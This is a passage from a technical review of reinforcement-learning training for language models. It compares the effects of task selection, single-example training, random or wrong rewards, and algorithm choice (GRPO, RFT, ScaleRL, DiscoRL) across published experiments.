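Training on the fifth of the problems that DEPO selected nearly matched training on the full set for all three models but never beat it. LIMR's method, which had matched the full set in the LIMR paper's own test, fell 3.5 to 4.7 points short in this comparison. Using a fifth of the problems saved almost no training time, because the model still made as many rollouts. Skipping some rollouts cut their number to 40% of the original and training time to a little over half.

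Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether models learn most from problems of medium difficulty. In *ExGRPO*, they trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on similar numbers of samples from OpenR1-Math. Each copy was trained only on problems within one range of its current pass rate: up to 25%, 25–75%, or 75% to just under 100%. The copy trained on the middle range improved most, and the other two did much worse than a model trained on everything.

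Zhan and colleagues then built a training method that replays old successful attempts, mostly on problems with pass rates near 50%. Across five models, it beat ordinary training by an average of 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on other reasoning tests. The method also changes which attempts the model learns from and how it learns from them, so the gains can't be attributed only to the choice of problems.

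### The claim of fivefold efficiency

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, found that training on problems of varied difficulty could work better than training on easy ones alone. They wrote programs that generate three kinds of problem: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, analysing graphs (networks of points and links), and tracking objects on a grid. They sorted the problems by how many of ten existing models solved them, then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either easy problems or an equal mix of easy, medium and hard ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems of mixed difficulty.

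| Kind of problem | Training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

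In counting, training on 100 mixed problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. The claim of up to five times the sample efficiency comes from this comparison, which is the most favourable in the table. With 500 problems each, training on the easy set gave a counting score almost nine points higher. Easy problems also worked better for graphs at every size, because larger graphs often made the model run out of space before it finished an answer.

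Bauer and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the run on 100 easy counting problems became unstable and scored below the untrained model. Chaudhry repeated the comparison at that size on a similar counting task, with three runs for each set. Training on the mixed set gave an average of 78.8% and training on the easy set 74.3%, but the three easy runs ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. On a separate set of harder problems, training on the easy set scored three points higher. Chaudhry called the result for GRPO inconclusive.

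### DataFlex-RL

The strongest evidence against selection comes from a much larger experiment. In *DataFlex-RL* (September 2026), Liang, Chen and colleagues compared 13 ways of using the same 15,000 problems, divided equally between mathematics, logic and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-base 12 times with each method, using the same 12 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), for 156 runs in all. They kept everything else about the training the same, including five rollouts per problem. The score is an average over 12 benchmarks, with mathematics, logic and science weighted equally.

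Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised the score from 42.01 to 49.77, a gain of 7.76 points. The next table shows how much each of eight selection or reweighting methods added to that gain.

| Change to ordinary training | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only problems with two or three successes in five | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
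| Keep the three rollouts with the most reward for their length | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Keep the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Give less weight to improbable tokens | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Give more weight to larger advantages | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| The same, with an exponential formula | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| Double the weight of rollouts with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |

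Every interval includes zero, so no method clearly beat uniform sampling. The averages, including the uniform baseline's, span only 0.97 points. If any of the four selection methods in the top half of the table helps in this setting, it probably helps by less than a point.

Three other methods changed the proportions of mathematics, logic and science during training. They scored 0.16 to 0.61 points higher than a fixed equal mixture, but the intervals for these differences also included zero. The fixed mixture scored 49.00. It seems to be the same policy as the uniform baseline, which scored 49.77 in a separate set of runs. Two sets of 12 runs with apparently identical policies therefore differed by 0.77 points, almost as much as the best and worst methods did. All three changing mixtures would have looked slightly harmful compared with the higher baseline.

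The results also show how easily one method can look best in a small study. Keeping the largest advantages was the best selection method in the first three seeds, but it fell below the baseline when all 12 were included. Liang and colleagues also ran the 13 configurations on Llama-3.1-8B-base. Training again raised the score substantially, from 10.87 to 21.12, but no method stood out on both models.

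The selection methods in this experiment act only after the model has generated its rollouts, so they can't save the compute spent on them. They also don't replace the rollouts they discard, whereas DAPO, the algorithm that inspired the first method in the table, draws extra problems to do so. The experiment doesn't test a shortlist of problems drawn up in advance, as *LIMR* does. DataFlex-RL is therefore good evidence that re-sorting the same rollouts adds little, but weaker evidence about choosing problems before the model attempts them.

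### How the benchmarks change the winner

Liang and colleagues also ranked nine configurations, each trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds, in two ways. One ranking used the balanced average of 12 benchmarks. The other used five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, but no logic benchmarks.

On the balanced average, the best methods were keeping the most reward for length and keeping problems of middling difficulty. On the mathematics-heavy average, they were keeping the largest advantages and doubling the weight of middling rewards. The two rankings clearly don't agree. Their correlation was −0.33, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, though with only nine configurations a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

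They disagree because a method can help in one subject and hurt in another. Doubling the weight of middling rewards, for example, gave the highest average in logic and the lowest in science. Changing how the 12 benchmarks were weighted made much less difference than leaving logic out. *LIMR* used only mathematics benchmarks, so the method it found best might not be best on a wider test.

### Large gains from one training example

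Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. Careful selection therefore seems either extremely powerful or unnecessary.

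Another problem, which worked about as well, asks for the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model was already very likely to get every step right except the final cube root. The supplied answer, 12.8, is slightly off, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7.

Most other problems worked nearly as well. Of the 14 that Wang and colleagues tried individually, 12 raised the score by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the dataset and one that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. Even those added 18 and 9 points. It seems that nearly any solvable problem could bring out most of the improvement.

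Wang and colleagues then changed which answer to the sail problem earned the reward:

| Rewarded answer | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the supplied answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929,725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |

The model would almost never answer 929,725, so in nearly every group no answer earned a reward, and the model learned almost nothing from the reward. The training objective also contained a term that encourages varied output, and that term alone raised the score to 63.4%. About three quarters of the total gain therefore required no information about whether an answer was right.

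Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some single problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, to the model learning to format its answers. Before training, the model responded to one sample problem by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Training on the sail problem produced a further improvement beyond formatting.

The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%, so this model learned little from either. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem written to combine several subjects also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and worked better than training on any single existing problem. The content of the problem may therefore matter somewhat.

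The results of one-example training also give reason to doubt the baselines in the selection studies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.0% on MATH-500 after training on 1,389 random problems in Li and colleagues' study, 72.5% after training on a random fifth of the problems in Tang and colleagues' study, and 76.0% after training on just 16 random problems in Wang and colleagues' study. Using more random problems can't really make training less effective, so differences in the training set-up must account for much of the gap. A selection method can therefore look impressive partly because the random baseline scored poorly.

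### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the training problems and changed what the grader rewarded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and improved with every reward they tried:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
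| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about the answer. Since the advantage $A$ is then independent of the rollout $o$, the average push on the weights, before any clipping, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla \ln \pi(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(o)\big] = 0$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the probability that the model produces the rollout. Single updates still move the weights, but at random.

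In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% stops rising at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

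More frequent use of code explains only part of the model's 21.4-point gain. If accuracy with and without code had each stayed the same, the rise in code use from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The model's answers must also have improved in some other way.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only accurate rewards gave steady improvement on new, program-generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, also support this explanation. The rewards not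 based on the correct answer changed Shao and colleagues' scores on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on newly generated problems, using versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. They trained two versions on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the rollouts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so most of the interest in the result comes from a few lucky runs.

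Mao and colleagues even replaced the questions with random tokens. With an instruction to solve a mathematics problem still in the prompt, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The later checkpoints evidently had mathematical skills that they weren't yet using reliably, and almost any training that resembled mathematics could occasionally bring them out.

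The effect often fails to appear in other models. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. They also repeated one-example training on several model families, and it worked consistently only on Qwen models. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, a single run with random rewards lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 67.3% to 47.7%, while correct rewards raised it to 78.7%.

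Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that some of the reported gains may be measured against baseline scores that are too low. They argue that if training really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, a comparison that needs no further training.

These results show that Qwen2.5-Math models can gain 20 points on MATH-500 while learning almost nothing from the tasks, so testing these models on that benchmark is a poor way to measure a task's value. The results don't show that graders or tasks are unimportant. *LIMR* relied heavily on this combination of models and benchmark. DEPO's results on the Llama-based model, and DataFlex-RL's on logic and science, are less vulnerable to this problem.

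### Why selection may have little left to add

GRPO already does much of what selecting tasks by difficulty is meant to do, because a task contributes nothing to the update when all the attempts in its group get the same reward. Chaudhry tested this by removing the 27 of 100 problems that would have given the untrained model no signal. The model scored 77.8% after GRPO training on the remaining 73 and 78.8% after training on all 100, a difference well within the noise.

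A shortlist also goes out of date during training. In the same experiment, blank groups, whose rollouts are wasted, made up 26–29% of the total in the first 25 steps and 61–70% in the last 25. A method that predicts which groups will be blank and skips them could save a lot of computing power even if it never raises the final score. DEPO's results fit this. The saving would matter more for long software tasks, where one rollout can cost several dollars, than for the short problems in these studies.

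The automatic filter can't detect every bad task. If a grader accepts an exploit, the group will often contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, so GRPO still trains on it. This may be why filtering out faulty tasks helped in Xiaomi's CodeMidas project while filtering by difficulty added so little in DataFlex-RL. GRPO also doesn't detect when two environments interfere with each other, which Zhu and colleagues' method for choosing environments is meant to prevent.

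None of this is evidence against creating new kinds of tasks. Every configuration in DataFlex-RL drew on the same 15,000 questions, and no weighting of them could have given the model practice at using a spreadsheet or repairing a large codebase. By contrast, He and colleagues' models did better on unfamiliar repositories and apps when their training covered more repositories and apps. A laboratory could therefore gain a great deal from kinds of tasks its pool lacks, even if better selection from that pool barely improves its model.

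## How much the learning algorithm changes the result on the same tasks

Yao thought the algorithm might be the most trivial part of reinforcement learning with language models. Most studies of task selection can't settle this, because they compare ways of choosing tasks for a single algorithm. To test it, researchers can keep the tasks fixed and vary the algorithm.

### What a fair comparison needs

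For a fair comparison, both algorithms have to start from the same base model and train on the same tasks with the same grader. They also need the same number of rollouts (attempts at the tasks), since extra attempts provide more training data.

Equal tuning is harder to arrange. Every algorithm has settings, such as the size of each update, and a researcher who tries nine combinations for one algorithm and only one for another will often find a difference even when the two are equally good. The best settings also depend on the environment, so settings that suit an algorithm on one set of tasks can make it perform worse on another. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents with one algorithm in two games. According to their fitted formulas, using 100 times as much computing power made the best batch size six times as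 large in one game but only about three times as large in the other.

The length of the run matters as well, because a method that leads after a short run can fall behind in a longer one.

### ScaleRL and the ceiling of a recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare algorithms over long runs. In most runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, giving it 16 attempts at each.

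They found that the pass rate $R_C$ after $C$ GPU-hours follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited computing power. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$. With these values, the model would make 79% of its possible gain in about 5,100 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000.

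The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and used it to accurately forecast the results up to 100,000.

Some changes to the algorithm raised the ceiling, and others mainly made the model approach it faster. The next table compares variants of ScaleRL. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in each ceiling.

| Variant | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
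|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, 768 rollouts per batch) | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |
| Up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 8 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Coding problems added (mathematics score) | 0.595 | 2,896 |

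The larger model raised the performance ceiling most, which supports the view that base models are important. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, but with them the model took more than four times as long to get halfway to its ceiling. A laboratory that compared these two changes with the standard version in a short run would have rejected both.

ScaleRL came from testing changes to an earlier recipe. The most striking result came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because one program generates the rollouts and another updates the weights, and they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO-style updates depend on the ratio of these probabilities, so small errors can distort the training.

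The rule for handling that ratio mattered too. GRPO and DAPO stop learning from a token once its probability has moved too far. An alternative called CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it, and it reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. By contrast, three ways of scaling the advantages performed about equally well. PipelineRL, which sends updated weights to the rollout generators while they are still writing, mostly saved time. (An appendix says it raised the ceiling as well, which conflicts with the paper's abstract.)

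These differences nearly disappeared when the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe. They trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, and the ceilings all fell within the margin of error. Going back to DAPO reduced $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, a model trained with four times the midpoint compute would have made 92% of its possible gain instead of 94%.

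One explanation is that the improvements overlap, so a good recipe can still work well with one weak part. CISPO, for instance, may make the model less sensitive to the errors that extra precision removes. The early estimates may also be unreliable. The early recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. By that point, a model following ScaleRL's curve would have made only 65% of its eventual gain, so the early recipe's estimated ceiling is partly a guess. Khatri and colleagues still advise keeping every part, since extra precision did help the larger model.

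Results differed more clearly between whole training recipes than between individual components. The researchers rebuilt published recipes based on GRPO, DAPO, and the methods behind the Magistral and MiniMax-M1 models, then used each to train the same model on the same problems. The recipes had different performance ceilings, and ScaleRL's was the highest. The GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

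This suggests that algorithms are not interchangeable, and it makes a shortage of tasks harder to establish. When a laboratory's training curve flattens, another algorithm might still get considerably more out of the same tasks, though the laboratory may conclude that its model has learned all it can from them.

The formula applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't estimate how much the ceiling would rise with better tasks. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the ceiling measures how well the model performs on one kind of problem, not on new kinds.

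ScaleRL also includes two rules about tasks. It ignores groups in which every rollout got the same reward, and it permanently drops a problem once the model has passed it at least 90% of the time. Each rule raised the ceiling in the early tests. This gives some experimental support for discarding mastered tasks, though some developers do so at a pass rate of about 70%, below the cutoff tested.

### GRPO against learning only from successes

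A simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), uses the same grader. The model attempts each task many times, then learns to imitate the attempts that the grader accepts. Unlike GRPO, RFT does not train on the failed attempts.

If GRPO outperformed RFT mainly because it ignores tasks the model always or never solves, RFT should do nearly as well on a set without such tasks. Chaudhry wrote down predictions, then tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on generated counting problems. The table shows average accuracy on 300 new problems over three runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

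| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| The 73 mixed problems solved in some attempts but not all | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

On the easy and mixed sets, both methods had 19,200 rollouts. On the set of 73, RFT had 14,016, but GRPO's lead was similar in all three rows, so GRPO's extra rollouts there probably explain little of it. The tuning favoured RFT, which used the best of nine combinations of settings for each set, while GRPO used one recipe from Bauer and colleagues.

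Chaudhry had predicted that removing the uninformative problems would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the 73 problems than on the full mixed set, so the selection closed none of the gap. The drop is too small to show that the selection made RFT worse, since running the same model on a different machine could change its score by 2.3 points.

Fresh rollouts explain part of GRPO's lead over RFT. In the tests above, RFT learned only from attempts by the untrained model, whereas GRPO collected new attempts at each of its 300 steps. Three rounds of RFT, each using attempts by the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rest came from learning from failures, comparing attempts within a group, refreshing the rollouts more often or using larger updates.

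Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29%, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO model trained on mixed problems 58%. RFT had few chances to learn from hard problems, because only 595 of the 7,961 successful attempts in the mixed set were on them. Limiting the number of examples from each problem might have helped RFT.

RFT barely improved on the untrained model, so the comparison used a weak version of the method. As Chaudhry notes, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that learning only from successes worked nearly as well as GRPO when the model made new attempts at every training step and had far more problems to practise on.

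With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. GRPO therefore made the model more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve. This matches what Yue and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, because the untrained model had almost no room to improve.

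The experiment covered one synthetic family of tasks and one model of 4 billion parameters. GRPO's lead over RFT was also much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 1.4 to 1.8 points. A model trained with GRPO to state its answer clearly, whether or not the answer was correct, did as well there as the models rewarded for correct answers. But the untrained model already scored 88%, which left less room for a difference.

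### GRPO against REINFORCE++ and PPO

Changing the algorithm can sometimes make up for a smaller model. REINFORCE++ judges each rollout against the whole batch instead of against other attempts at the same task. An attempt at an easy task can therefore look good simply because the task was easy. Researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with each algorithm in three text environments:

| Model and algorithm | TextCraft | BabyAI | SearchQA |
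|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 14.0% | 52.2% | 13.5% |
| 3 billion, REINFORCE++ | 28.0% | 70.0% | 13.3% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 75.0% | 93.3% | 25.8% |
| 7 billion, REINFORCE++ | 73.0% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 83.0% | 92.2% | 34.0% |

The smaller model trained with GRPO beat the larger one trained with REINFORCE++ in all three environments, but by only two tasks out of 100 in TextCraft and seven questions out of 400 in SearchQA. The smaller model did no better on SearchQA after REINFORCE++ than before any training, which suggests a failed run that better settings might have fixed.

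GRPO and PPO look much more alike in the scaling experiments by He and colleagues. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics and coding, the exponents with GRPO were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. With PPO they were 0.39, 0.24 and 0.11.

The similar exponents show that the value of more varied tasks doesn't depend much on the choice between GRPO and PPO. They don't show that the two algorithms work equally well, since one could have a higher loss throughout while both improved at the same rate.

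The algorithm can also affect which tasks are hard for a model. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with GRPO had the most trouble with expressions such as A/(B − C/D), where they must commit to the division before working out the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when its answer divided one number by a combination of three, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another. Models trained to imitate worked solutions learned the skills in a different order and didn't have this difficulty. A developer who changes the algorithm may therefore need to reassess which tasks are useful.

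### A learning rule discovered from environments

People usually design learning algorithms by hand. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how Google DeepMind instead trained a neural network to serve as the learning rule. The process repeats three steps:

1. Many agents play in separate environments. The shared network takes in their predictions and rewards and determines how their weights should change.
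2. The software estimates how well the agents perform after learning in this way.
3. It adjusts the shared network so that the agents would have learned better.

The network starts with random weights, so at first its rule is useless. In simplified form, the training searches for

$$\max_\eta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(\theta_i(\eta);\, E_i\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the weights of the shared network, $\theta_i(\eta)$ is the weights that an agent reaches by learning with that rule in environment $E_i$, and $J$ is the agent's performance. The robot engineers' problem had the same two levels, but they adjusted the environment and left the algorithm alone.

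The idea had worked before on a smaller scale. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found a rule using only toy environments, and agents trained with it still learned to play Atari games to some extent. In the 2025 project, DeepMind first used 57 Atari games to discover a rule called Disco57, which was then used to train agents in two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. DeepMind added those collections to the discovery process to produce a second rule, Disco103.

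*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103, a learning rule discovered by DeepMind, can match or beat rules designed by people on Atari, ProcGen and the survival game Crafter. DeepMind had used Atari and ProcGen to discover the rule, so only Crafter was new to it. The rule improved with more experience overall and with more, and more varied, environments, according to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues.

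DiscoRL makes it harder to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the tasks. If a researcher replaced PPO with Disco103 and kept the tasks fixed, any improvement would count as the effect of a better algorithm, but that algorithm was itself discovered through training in a large collection of environments. A shortage of varied environments could therefore hold back algorithms as well as models. However, developers can reuse a discovered algorithm on new tasks, so they could benefit from environments they don't own.

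Discovering a learning rule takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts it at about 34.2 billion steps of play for Disco57. The published tests used games, so they don't show that a discovered rule would beat GRPO or ScaleRL at training a language model.

### Comparing the effects of algorithms and tasks

The largest effects of both kinds are around ten percentage points:

| What changed | Effect in points | What the researchers measured |
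|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: extra precision in an early recipe (Khatri and colleagues) | 9 | Estimated ceiling on similar problems |
| Algorithm: one part of the full ScaleRL recipe (Khatri and colleagues) | Within about 2 | Estimated ceiling on similar problems |
| Algorithm: GRPO instead of RFT (Chaudhry) | 8.4 to 10.9 | Accuracy on similar problems |
| Algorithm: GRPO instead of REINFORCE++, 7 billion parameters | 7.8 to 10.0 | Success in the training environments |
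| Tasks: mixed instead of easy problems, with GRPO (Chaudhry) | 4.4, uncertain | Accuracy on similar problems |
| Tasks: eight worlds instead of one, with 64 environments in both cases (He and colleagues) | 8.1 to 8.4 | Success in unfamiliar repositories and apps |
| Tasks: different division of the data budget (He and colleagues) | 14 | Success on several kinds of task |
| Tasks: selecting or reweighting within one pool (Liang and colleagues) | −0.9 to +0.1 | Average of 12 benchmarks |

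Most of these figures can't be compared directly. The ceilings are estimates for unlimited computing power, while the other rows give results at the end of real runs. The comparison of worlds tested models in unfamiliar places, which is harder than testing them on more problems of the kind they trained on. The two runs behind the 14-point difference used the same computing power, but they also differed in how much feedback the grader gave along the way.

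The size of an effect also depends on what it is measured against. GRPO's lead over RFT is large partly because RFT hardly improved the model, and comparing two good algorithms would probably show a smaller difference. Similarly, training on a single repository is a poor choice that few developers would make.

Chaudhry's two rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same model, test and number of rollouts. In them, changing the algorithm had about twice as much effect as changing the difficulty of the problems. But all of the problems involved counting, so the comparison doesn't cover the kind of change people mean when they call tasks the bottleneck, such as adding a new type of software.

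A direct test would vary the algorithm and the range of tasks in the same experiment. The closest work is by He and colleagues, who ran GRPO and PPO on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but their published comparison of the two algorithms gives exponents instead of success rates. Khatri and colleagues worked on a much larger scale but changed the tasks only once, when they added coding problems, and didn't repeat that run with another training recipe. No published experiment of that size seems to vary both the algorithm and the tasks.

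A large laboratory could afford such an experiment. Testing two algorithms on two sets of tasks, with three runs of each combination, would take 12 runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the total would be 192,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what Khatri and colleagues used. Long software tasks would need more GPU-hours, because each rollout takes much longer than an attempt at a mathematics problem.
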